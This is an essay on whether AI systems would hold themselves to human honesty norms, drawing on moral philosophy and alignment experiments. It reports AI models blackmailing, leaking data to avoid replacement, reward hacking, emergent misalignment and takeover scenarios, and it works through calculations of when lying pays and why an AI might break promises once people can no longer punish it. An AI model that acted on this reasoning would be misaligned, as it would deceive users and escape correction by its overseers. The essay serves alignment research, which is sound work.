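The AI that plans to lie to Bob may never have asserted line 1. It believes that *people think* Alice ought not to deceive Bob, and consistency then commits it only to believing that people would think the same about its own lie. Hare accepted that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by declining to make moral judgements, and he took this to be why no "is" entails an "ought".

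But the AI may find it hard to avoid making "ought" judgements of its own. Suppose that Bob signs the contract and then refuses to pay. If the AI tells him that he owes the money, and means it, it has made such a judgement, which someone can then use to criticise the AI's own conduct.

Thomas Nagel used this kind of argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard, 1993) illustrates it with a man who is tormenting a stranger. We ask him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Nagel thinks the man should see that he would resent it as well as dislike it, and that resenting it involves thinking his tormentor has a reason to stop. Since he would be just some person or other to that tormentor, he must think that anyone's suffering gives other people a reason to stop causing it, including the suffering he is causing now.

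An AI without social instincts might dislike Bob's refusal to pay without resenting it. People who have to cancel a picnic dislike the rain, but they don't think the rain has a reason to stop. The AI could regard Bob in the same way. It could still tell him that he owes the money, but only because saying so tends to work. Byrnes would also trace a reaction like resentment to social instincts, so an argument that begins with resentment may assume something the AI lacks.

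Nagel can start from a more basic premise, though, which is that the AI treats its need for the signature as a reason to act. He thinks that an agent with reasons must be able to look at itself from outside, as one person among others who are equally real. From that viewpoint, "I need this signature" becomes "someone needs this signature". If that is still a reason to act, then other people's needs are reasons too, including Bob's need to know what he is signing.

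This is the best reply to an AI that makes no moral judgements, since it requires only that the AI have reasons of its own. Its weakness is that an agent can be consistent in more than one way. Korsgaard contrasts the principle that everyone has a reason to promote *their own* happiness with the principle that everyone has a reason to promote *anyone's*. Both principles treat everyone alike. An AI that accepted only the first, or a version of it about goals, could consistently lie to Bob while granting that he has every reason to see through the lie. In the same way, a chess player can grant that her opponent has every reason to take her queen and still try to prevent it.

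### An AI that claims to be different

An AI might make real moral judgements about people but deny that they apply to itself, because it is not human. Rini describes a tradition from Aristotle through Hume to Bernard Williams which holds that morality grows out of the nature of the beings that live by it, so beings with a different nature might have a different morality. Robots won't be born, grow old or have children, so if left to themselves they might come to care about different things. Rini imagines robots that are as careful not to damage sofas as we are not to hurt babies.

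The natural answer is that if Alice's lie was wrong because it led Bob to sign a contract he would have refused had he known the truth, then the AI's lie is wrong for the same reason. Being human might matter to some norms, such as those about looking after one's parents, but it is hard to see why it would matter to this one, since Bob ends up with the same bad contract.

The AI could still look for an exception. Hare distinguished between universal rules, which name no individuals, and general rules, which cover a wide range of cases. A rule can be universal and still very specific. "Any AI may lie to a trusting customer when nobody is checking" is universal because it names no individual, yet it permits exactly what this AI wants to do.

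Hare answered by asking whether the AI could honestly accept the rule whatever position it was in, including Bob's. An AI in Bob's position would have goals that the lie would frustrate, so it should find the rule hard to accept. Hare worried about a "fanatic" so devoted to an ideal that he would accept the rule even if it harmed him. He later argued that such people usually fail to give proper weight to their own interests, including those they would have in someone else's place.

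This reply works for anyone who cares what would happen to them in Bob's place. To make it work for everyone, Hare had to claim that imagining oneself as another person already involves giving weight to that person's wishes. On his view, if I imagine that I am Napoleon, I must to some extent want Napoleon to win at Waterloo. But an AI could calculate precisely what Napoleon wanted, and what he would do to get it, without wanting him to win. Hare treats concern for the other person as part of imagining being them, while Byrnes thinks social instincts have to add it. The philosopher Zeno Vendler doubted Hare's claim for a different reason. He thought Hare had moved from a fact about the word "I" to the much stranger idea that the same self could occupy anybody's position.

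### An AI that agrees and is not moved

Suppose that the AI accepts line 4 and lies to Bob anyway. Hare would say that it didn't sincerely accept line 4. He may be right about the word "ought", but calling the AI insincere only redescribes its lack of a motive to tell Bob the truth, without giving it one.

On Nagel's view, when the AI judges that Alice ought to be honest, it accepts a justification for her being honest. If it makes the same judgement about itself without accepting a justification for its own honesty, it is thinking of itself as something other than one agent among many. Nagel compared this mistake to solipsism, the belief that only oneself is real. He did not claim that his argument makes moral scepticism impossible, but wrote that the best one can do against sceptics is to make their position harder to maintain, by showing how much else in their thinking they would have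 to change.

Rejecting the norm may be hard for a person, because few of us could bear to think of everyone else as less real than we are. An AI might be able to reject it without thinking this. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, notes that infants and foraging animals build maps of their surroundings that are not centred on themselves, since such maps make for better predictions. A capable AI would surely do the same, and its world model would represent it as one agent among billions, all equally real. But people can find themselves on a map without losing interest in where they want to go. Similarly, the AI could believe that others are as real as itself, as Nagel demands, and still be moved only by its own goals.

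Line 4 would motivate an AI that cared about acting on good reasons, as Kennett thinks conscientious autistic people do. But that concern is itself a motive, and the argument from consistency doesn't supply it.

Thomas, in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, reports that Nicholas Sturgeon refuted Nagel's argument so decisively in 1974 that Nagel himself abandoned it. Thomas offers a revised version, while Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, contends that any argument of this kind must fail.

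Even if the argument from consistency succeeded, it might produce the wrong norm. The reasons Nagel defended in 1970 are reasons for *anyone* to promote something, and an AI moved by them would still lie to stop the five cheating traders. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel allowed that some reasons belong only to a particular agent. In his example, as Korsgaard describes it, wanting to climb Kilimanjaro gives a person a reason to make the climb but gives nobody else a reason to help. Nagel put the traditional restrictions on one's own conduct in the same broad class, including the rule against lying even when a lie would have the best results. He traced these restrictions to an agent's special relationship to its own actions. A first-person preference against deceiving belongs in this class, so seeing oneself as merely one agent among many would not be enough to produce it.

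Korsgaard thinks morality is about how we should relate to one another, and that the whole debate goes wrong from the start by treating it as a matter of what we should bring about. On her account, people's interests become reasons for others because of the attitude people take towards each other. This fits the norm against lying much better than a focus on outcomes does, since a liar wrongs the person being lied to as well as adding to the total harm. But it also makes the norm depend on that attitude, which an AI that regards Bob as an obstacle has not taken.

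An argument from consistency is more likely to persuade an AI that already holds itself to some norm. If it refuses to tell outright lies, for example, someone might persuade it that showing people a misleading chart is no better.

### When honesty pays

An AI that rejects all of this may still want something from Bob. Suppose that a lie would gain it 10, which it keeps whatever happens, and that it would lose 100 if Bob found out. On average,

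value of lying = 10 − 100 × chance that Bob finds out

If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the AI loses 10 on average by lying. At 10% it breaks even, and at 5% it gains 5. More generally, lying benefits the AI on average when the chance of getting caught is below the gain from lying divided by the loss from getting caught, which is 10% here.

Much of what a liar can lose is future business. If each further deal with Bob is worth 5 to the AI, and Bob will never deal with it again after catching it in a lie, then the AI has less to lose as fewer deals remain, and lying becomes more tempting.

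| Deals still to come | Loss if Bob finds out | When a lie worth 10 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | If the chance of discovery is below 10% |
| 8 | 40 | If the chance of discovery is below 25% |
| 4 | 20 | If the chance of discovery is below 50% |
| 2 | 10 | Unless discovery is certain |
| 0 | 0 | Always |

Game theorists have studied the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating is often in each player's interest. A simple strategy called Tit for Tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, does well against a wide variety of opponents. But if both players know which round is the last, they can cheat in that round without fear of retaliation.

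An AI that reasoned this way could be honest for years without applying the norm to itself. It would have to work out each time whether honesty still served its interests, as Holmes's bad man does with the law. Kant called good conduct of this sort "contingent and precarious". Human institutions still rely on it heavily, and Bob might reasonably settle for it if he could be sure of catching most lies.

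### Becoming an agent that others can trust

The philosopher David Gauthier thought self-interest could take an agent further than this. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that moral principles are principles of rational choice, and that people can expect to do better by keeping to them even though they didn't choose them for that purpose. He contrasted a straightforward maximiser, which does whatever best serves its preferences at the time, with a constrained maximiser, which keeps to fair terms with others disposed to do the same, even when it could gain by breaking them. The constrained maximiser avoids being exploited by withdrawing its cooperation when it expects others to cheat.

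Suppose an honest deal with Bob is worth 6 to an AI and a dishonest one is worth 10. Bob never discovers a lie afterwards, but he deals only with AIs he judges trustworthy. The average results for honest and dishonest AIs depend on how often he judges correctly.

| How often Bob judges correctly | Constrained maximiser | Straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 1 |
| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
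| 50% | 3 | 5 |

If Bob is a good judge, the honest AI does much better, because the other one rarely gets a deal. The numbers are invented, but they show how honesty could benefit an AI even if no lie were ever discovered. The example also gives a reason to doubt Byrnes's claim that most agents would almost definitely not find it useful to change their goals, because if other people can see what sort of agent you are, becoming a different sort may be the best way to get what you want.

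An AI that made this change would partly apply the norm to itself. It would be disposed to keep its word to Bob, and would do so even when a lie was profitable and safe. This disposition would cover only those who were willing to cooperate and had something to offer, so it would be narrower than the ordinary norm against deceiving people.

Gauthier's critics have mostly attacked the step from having the disposition to acting on it. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument that it is rational to acquire the disposition for its benefits and, once you have it, to act morally towards similar agents. But acting on a useful disposition can be foolish. A tenant might benefit from a temper so violent that no landlord dares to evict him. If a landlord evicts him anyway, hitting the landlord will only get the tenant arrested. Similarly, once the AI's trustworthy character has led Bob to sign,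 a straightforward maximiser would see no further reason to be honest.

*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) adds that Gauthier never specified how agents would come to constrain their own future choices. This may be less of a problem for an AI than for a person, because an AI might be able to rewrite part of itself, or ask its developers to train it, until it could no longer bring itself to break an agreement. It would then keep its promises whether or not doing so counted as rational. But it would also have reason to make the constraint as narrow as possible, and it would have no reason to change at all if it could look trustworthy to Bob without changing.

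Gauthier eventually gave up trying to derive cooperation from maximising. In the late essays collected in *Rational Deliberation*, he calls the usual theory of rational choice mistaken and proposes one based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.) On the new theory, an AI that cheats Bob may be irrational. But neither this theory nor Kant's argument would persuade an AI whose training had made it a maximiser.

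### Agreements without feelings

Railton is more hopeful about artificial agents. He argues that an AI could take part in something like a social contract if it could foresee the results of its actions, weigh benefits and harms to itself and others, make commitments, and regulate its own behaviour. People could then negotiate terms with it that both sides would keep for mutual benefit. Loyalty, guilt and forgiveness help people live by norms, but he sees no sign that they are necessary.

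Railton's precedent is the corporation, broadly defined to include governments, universities and trade unions. These bodies have no feelings or unified consciousness, and their aims often differ from ours, but they still make contracts, hold themselves to rules and police one another's compliance. The obvious difficulty is that they consist of people. A company may turn down a profitable fraud because an accountant would be ashamed to sign the papers. Railton also says that dealing with such bodies has required countervailing institutions, and that this is still a work in progress.

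He also argues that responsiveness to ethics may be hard to separate from general intelligence. In trust games, where one player hands over money and the other decides how much to give back, strongly Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the selfish, "economically rational" strategy. No known community mostly plays this way, and those that cooperate most effectively depart from it furthest. Likewise, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster by pooling their data than by each using what it knew to gain an advantage over the rest.

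This shows why a *group* of AIs would benefit from honesty. A single car might do even better by taking everyone's data and contributing none, unless the others could detect this and shut it out. The argument also doesn't show that people belong to the group. AIs could be honest with each other because they learn so much from each other, and still lie to people.

Railton thinks an AI could understand people by simulating their states without reliving them, and could respond well to them if it gave their goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. That seems right, but Byrnes holds that social instincts are what lead humans to give other people's goals that kind of weight, and that an AI will not do so by default. The two views are compatible, because Railton asks how an ethically sensitive AI might be possible, while Byrnes predicts what will happen if nobody works out how to make one.

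### When one side no longer needs the other

Bargains of this kind depend on each side having something the other wants or being able to hurt the other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case where this stops being true in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine an AI that people could still shut down. It promises that if we let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future we would find wonderful. They think it would break its promise, because it wouldn't value promises for their own sake and nobody could punish it once it became a superintelligence.

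This AI is in the bottom row of the table of deals with Bob. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the European powers that made treaties with Native American peoples and drove them off the land once those peoples could no longer resist. They also mention the East India Company, which helped Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal and soon ruled Bengal itself. They grant that other rulers generously rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed, so humans do sometimes act honourably despite a great difference in power.

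They explain this by the way honour evolved. A good reputation brings benefits only in the distant future, and genes that would make people keep their word only when their reputation was at stake were hard to evolve. A general distaste for lying and cheating evolved more easily, and it still operates when people calculate that dishonesty would benefit them. They doubt that training would happen to give an AI the same shortcut. If they are right, people are honest in the bottom row of the table because evolution did not make them good enough at calculating their interests.

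Gauthier's constrained maximiser seems to offer an answer, since the AI could bind itself while it was still weak. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it might be able to, but object that people could not tell whether it had. They compare us to someone buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $8,000, the car is worth buying only if the chance that it works is above 80%. If the salesmen can see which customers know nothing about engines, they will show them the broken cars, and their assurances will be worthless. An AI could offer us tools for checking its honesty, but we would have to trust its claim that the tools worked.

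They do think that sufficiently capable AIs could trust each other. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they both work, studied programs that could read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots will cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Neither can cheat the other, because FairBot couldn't prove that a program would cooperate if that program was going to cheat. People can't read an AI's mind this way, and to rely on its promise they would have to read the mind of the superintelligence it would become.

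The objection doesn't refute Gauthier, but it shows that his argument depends on Bob judging the AI accurately. If Bob is right 62.5% of the time or less, the straightforward maximiser does better, and a smarter AI will be better at misleading him. Better tools for reading AI systems would help him. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if someone has trained them to talk like honourable people. But they don't think such an AI can make promises that bind what it will become, any more than a four-year-old can make promises that bind the adult.

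### Whether human honesty depends on the chance of getting caught

Approval Reward might be open to the same objection. If people are honest only because there is always some chance they will be caught lying, then human social instincts would not keep an AI honest once it was powerful enough to be sure of getting away with a lie. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he presents both sides as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

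When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. The pessimist argues that he does so only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could come up with lies that it couldn't even imagine anyone discovering, and then nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward is useful only for getting some cooperation out of people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame each other.

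The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride, which doesn't depend on getting caught. Byrnes mostly cares about being honest and correct, so he fears being dishonest or wrong, even in private, rather than being found out.

This distinction matters because a cautious AI can look much like an honest one. If the AI in the earlier calculation feared discovery enough to count it as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a lie would be worth telling only when the chance of discovery was below 1%. The AI would turn down many more lies, but it would keep looking for one that was safe enough. Byrnes expects that a ruthless AI of this kind would wait until it had a really good plan. One of his readers argued that a sufficiently risk-averse AI would almost never plot a takeover, whatever its goals, as long as cooperating with people was more likely to work than rebelling. But that condition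 would no longer hold if the AI had a large enough advantage in power.

The pessimist then argues that pride needs occasional contact with reality, and that people with unchecked power over others tend to start behaving badly or irrationally. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and who Byrnes thinks stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Byrnes admits that Lee's power was not absolute. The optimist also suggests that if human pride does need periodic reinforcement, engineers might find the cause and adjust it in an AI, so that its pride would last even without the risk of being found out.

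The pessimist doubts that they could, because of a dilemma about learning. Suppose a signal teaches the AI which thoughts count as honest. If the AI keeps learning from it, new technologies will eventually create situations in which the signal no longer matches what its designers meant by honesty. If the AI stops learning from it, the AI's picture of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did.

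Byrnes concludes that motives like honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup. He suspects that the AI would need to start from something like his own delight in understanding things. He leans towards letting the AI keep learning, as people do. If it already valued its honesty, he would rely on it to foresee threats to that honesty and protect it.

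## How language models come to treat human norms as their own

A large language model may already have the kind of starting point Byrnes has in mind, because it learns from the writing of people who value their own honesty. When the model has to predict what follows "I could have charged him for a new gearbox, but I", a good guess is "couldn't bring myself to". From millions of sentences like this, it can learn how people apply norms to themselves as well as to each other. Critics of Byrnes's argument can therefore reply that an AI doesn't need social instincts if it can copy a habit those instincts produced in people.

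### How a model acquires an "I"

Prediction alone does not give a model a character of its own. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the opening of a story to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only learned to predict text. In the completed story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what David wanted and what he owed Linda. It could also have written a more scrupulous David, because human writing contains both sorts of people.

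Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant. They show it good answers, let it write its own, and reinforce the ones they prefer. Marks and colleagues think that this training picks out and refines one of the many personas, or characters, that the model has already learned to simulate. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and the model becomes more like a character who would give that answer.

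An example with invented numbers shows how this could help with norms. Suppose that, in human writing, helpful professionals who are sincerely honest outnumber those who are honest only when someone might check by 4 to 1. During training, the Assistant admits a mistake that the user was bound to discover. Both kinds of professional would do this, so the odds that the Assistant is sincere stay at 4 to 1. Then it admits a mistake that nobody would have noticed. If a sincere professional would do this 90% of the time and the other kind 10%, the odds rise to 36 to 1.

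The robot with the secret reward button also received rewards that fitted both being honest and seeming honest, but it had no reason to favour honesty at the start. A language model has such a reason, because it has read about many honest people, and sincerity explained most of their honest behaviour. The first-person problem may also be easier for a language model, because the norms in its training text are often already written in the first person.

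Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an assistant that has to keep its instructions secret. If developers train it to claim that it has no instructions, they reward a lie, and the Assistant may become more willing to lie about other things. They would do better to train it to say that it can't reveal its instructions.

Some evidence for this view comes from the models' internal activity. Researchers have found patterns that appear when people in ordinary text are being secretive or flattering. When they switched these patterns on artificially, the Assistant became secretive or flattering too. The model's representation of the Assistant is also close to its representations of helpful human professionals. A language model seems to build the Assistant largely out of its concepts of people, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn about people as things unlike itself.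 Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding these reused concepts than at finding new ones, which would make the overlap between the Assistant and the model's concepts of people look larger than it is.

### When one bad habit changes the whole character

If a model's standards belong to a persona, changing the persona should change many standards at once. This happened in the 2025 experiment, when models trained on insecure code expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Their new training set was tiny compared with the models' original training data, and it contained only code, with no suggestion that AIs should enslave anyone (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

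A possible explanation follows from the calculation about the two professionals. Suppose a sincere professional would hide a security flaw in a customer's program once in 1,000 opportunities, and the other kind would do so once in 10. A single example of the Assistant doing this would change the odds from 36 to 1 in favour of sincerity to nearly 3 to 1 against it.

When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious. We would expect this if the model learns from what an action implies about a character, since an honest teacher might write flawed code for a class. Researchers also found an internal pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled the misbehaviour and was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

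Emergent misalignment is good evidence that models do not store their norms as a list of unrelated rules. But it also suggests that a model could lose many of its norms at once. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, reports that mixing good examples into the bad training data made models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests. The misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the setting where the model had learned it. One model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes behaved well in general, but not in settings like the harmful part of its training.

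### Learning from text about AIs

A model can also learn about its own character from descriptions. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model wrote in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin. This is called out-of-context reasoning because the model uses a fact from its training that isn't in the prompt. Like Perry in the supermarket, the model needed information about who it was before it could act on the fact, and the instruction to respond as Pangolin supplied that information.

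In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that training a model on documents discussing how AI models cheat on their training tasks could make it cheat more, even if the documents contained no demonstrations of cheating. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test the effect of text about AIs. They asked each model, acting as an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations involving deception, power or shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about well-behaved AIs. It also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

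In one comparison, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the web text, so the model learned mainly from writing about other things, including people. It chose the bad action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on all the text. Training on text about AIs had therefore made the ordinary model worse, and imitating people may be a better default than imitating the AIs of science fiction. But 31% is still a lot, given that choosing at random would produce a rate of 50%.

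After Tice and colleagues trained both models as assistants and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment. The assistant training also did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use to teach reasoning.

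OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) added that step. Midtraining is a stage between learning from general text and learning to be an assistant. The researchers trained models similar to o4-mini on the same documents about good or bad AIs, then on reasoning tasks without any safety training. The documents still made some difference on questions like those they described. On more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as one trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

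Explanations may work better than examples of good behaviour alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed with their cheese experiment that reasons can determine which value a model learns. They also tested a more serious case, in which models working as a company's email agent found out that they might be replaced and could prevent it by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data. One model did so 68% of the time and another 54%. The researchers then trained the models on documents explaining the principles they were supposed to follow, and afterwards on simple conversations that followed those principles. The rates fell to 5% and 7%. Training on conversations that included reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

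Li and colleagues also compared bare rules with longer sets of principles. One model that learned only the bare rules reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. This is encouraging, given the worry that an AI would learn to interpret honesty in whatever way suits it.

A model may learn a character's values from documents without fully identifying with that character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large, well-constructed set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

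### Learning from text about people

All of this text was about AIs, so it doesn't test whether a judgement about Alice can become a standard for the AI. Cocola and colleagues (2026), in *Story Imprinting*, came closer to testing this by training models on short stories whose characters were all human. In one set of 6,000 stories, a helpful person gives good advice, but in some stories another character insults them and they switch to subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had conversations with the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about everyday problems the stories did not cover. When only 100 of the stories included the switch to harmful advice, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and never when the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, it gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1% of the time.

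In another experiment, characters in stories gave helpful advice about spreadsheets. They never mentioned a preference, but their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. After reading the stories, Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, was given pairs of tasks and chose one from each. Some pairs involved tasks from the stories, and others involved tasks that the stories never mentioned.

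| Stories the model read | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No attitude suggested | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers like spreadsheets and dislike emotional support | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers dislike spreadsheets and like emotional support | 16% | 32% |

This challenges the lesson that Byrnes's reader drew from ice cream. Kimi did come to favor spreadsheets, at least in its choices, after reading about people who seemed to enjoy them.

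Models are also more likely to pick up habits from characters similar to themselves. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, Kimi picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. GPT-4.1 also copied people with links to elite universities more than otherwise identical people from less prestigious ones. The characters did not need to be AIs, since AI characters produced no significantly greater effect in preliminary tests.

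But in these experiments the models copied what characters do or like. A model that represented itself as similar to Alice might therefore copy her lie, as GPT-4.1 copied the sabotage. To learn the norm, it would have to adopt the judgment of the people who condemn her.

One of the experiments involves moral opinions. In one version, characters from elite, universities argued for protecting future generations, while characters from other universities argued for helping people alive today. In the other version, the positions were swapped. GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers 55% of the time when the elite characters favoured the future and 21% when they favoured the present. Its choices between charities also changed. So a model can adopt a moral view from human characters, although choosing a charity doesn't test whether it would follow a norm that conflicted with its own goals.

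*Story Imprinting* also complicates the persona selection model, because a story about a woman who mentions bees whenever someone tells her not to do something is no evidence about the Assistant's character. Cocola and colleagues suggest that the model simply carries a pattern from one situation to another that it represents similarly. The effect was much weaker when they mixed the stories into more ordinary training text for a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so not every novel may have this much influence.

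Text about people can also lead a model to take Bob's place instead of Alice's. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on documents about why people use chatbots. In one set of documents, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. The copy trained on the documents about exploiters saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In a game where it could send up to $10 to a partner who might send some back, that copy sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others and $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

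The suspicious copy also behaved more like an exploiter. Kumar and colleagues put one such copy in each of 15 groups that shared a limited resource. All 15 groups used it up, and every copy had privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. When the copy had read about helpful users instead, 14 of the 15 groups kept the resource going for the full 12 months. The suspicious copy may have imitated the people it read about, or it may have decided to cheat before anyone cheated it.

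Training a model to play a human can also change how it behaves as an AI. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that learned to react as an ordinary person with a certain belief, such as "I am worthless", while talking to a counsellor. When the researchers prompted them to act as a standard assistant or gave them no role, between 44% and 88% of the change remained. Models trained to think themselves worthless were also less likely to state a need of their own. Since models can carry a belief about themselves from a human role into an assistant's role, they might also carry over a standard.

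### From advising people to behaving well

Kutasov and colleagues ran the closest experiment to the Alice-and-Bob case. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. They then tried training on conversations in which a *user* could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude advised the user what to do. This reduced the rate to about 1%, using about a tenth as much text.

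Practising giving advice to people changed what Claude did when it faced a choice of its own. For this model, at least, judgements about what others should do were not completely separate from its standards for itself. They can be separate, because an adviser does not have to accept the rule behind the advice. A meat-eater, for example, can warn a vegetarian friend that a dish contains meat.

Byrnes could still reply to this experiment. Claude wrote the advice as Claude, and a separate step rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, which contains rules for Claude itself. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. Claude had also learned to follow many norms before this training, and Byrnes had conceded that the step from Alice to oneself is easier for an AI that wants to follow human norms.

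Nobody seems to have tested whether training a model on bare moral judgements about people changes its own conduct. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) comes close. It trained models on moral judgements, but measured how well they judged, not how they behaved.

A direct test could use an invented norm, which the model would have no earlier habit of following. Suppose people in an imaginary country think it wrong to quote a price without saying who set it. Researchers could train two copies of a model, each on a different set of stories about people who sometimes do this. The same acts would appear equally often in both sets, but the neighbours would condemn them in one set and shrug in the other. Neither set would include an AI or anyone saying "I shouldn't do that".

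Each copy would then sell something for a user when leaving out who set the price would help the sale and no one could find out. If the first copy could state the norm but broke it as often as the second, the result would support Byrnes. If it followed the norm more often, it would have applied a rule about others to itself. Further training that rewarded breaking the norm would show how long this lasted. Even a positive result would not settle what happens in an AI that has never imitated people, because the model would already have learned a general habit of applying norms to itself from its earlier training on human text.

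### Whether the habit lasts

Byrnes notes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that other pessimists call the decency of today's language models brittle. He mainly doubts the decency of future systems, which he doesn't expect to learn by imitating people. Even if they do, he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence and competition to favour AIs that are more determined and more willing to bend rules.

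Some experiments support the charge of brittleness. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for trading voyages. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about AIs that follow a charter of fair principles, and then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the fair choice and the most profitable one later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training examples (2%) instead favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%, though in conversation the model endorsed the charter about as much as before.

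Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's effect. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter made a difference of 34% after training on example answers but only 8% after reinforcement learning. The motive faded even though the tasks never rewarded breaching the charter.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what models said and how later training affected them. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (earning reward by cheating on a task) as acceptable, and the models came to speak well of it. If the models had really stopped connecting reward hacking with bad character, learning to cheat should not have made them behave badly in other ways, but it did. Telling the models in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable did prevent this.

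On the other hand, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which may explain much of the difference. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. The o3 experiment showed that reinforcement learning without safety training can make a model increasingly responsive to its grader. An inherited norm therefore seems most likely to last if later training keeps rewarding it, or at least rarely rewards breaking it.

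Another worry is that the Assistant may not control what the model does. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures of a language model. In one, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In the other, it is an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. If the second picture is right, the Assistant could sincerely hold itself to human norms while something else determined the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely personas explain that behaviour. Evans guesses that most sophisticated planning happens through personas, but he thinks reward hacking may reveal a motive that is not fully part of the Assistant.

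### Whether safe motives have to be human

In an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI could be safe even if its motives were rather alien. He was answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect current methods to produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives. They think a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world that is worthless to us.

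Carlsmith thinks training on human writing makes this less likely, because a model learns what "honesty" means very early. Evolution could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, since they had no concept of a gene. He thinks that having the concept of honesty early makes it more likely to become part of what the AI wants, though he grants that an AI could understand honesty and not care about it. He also objects that pessimists count every strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many times models behave well in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

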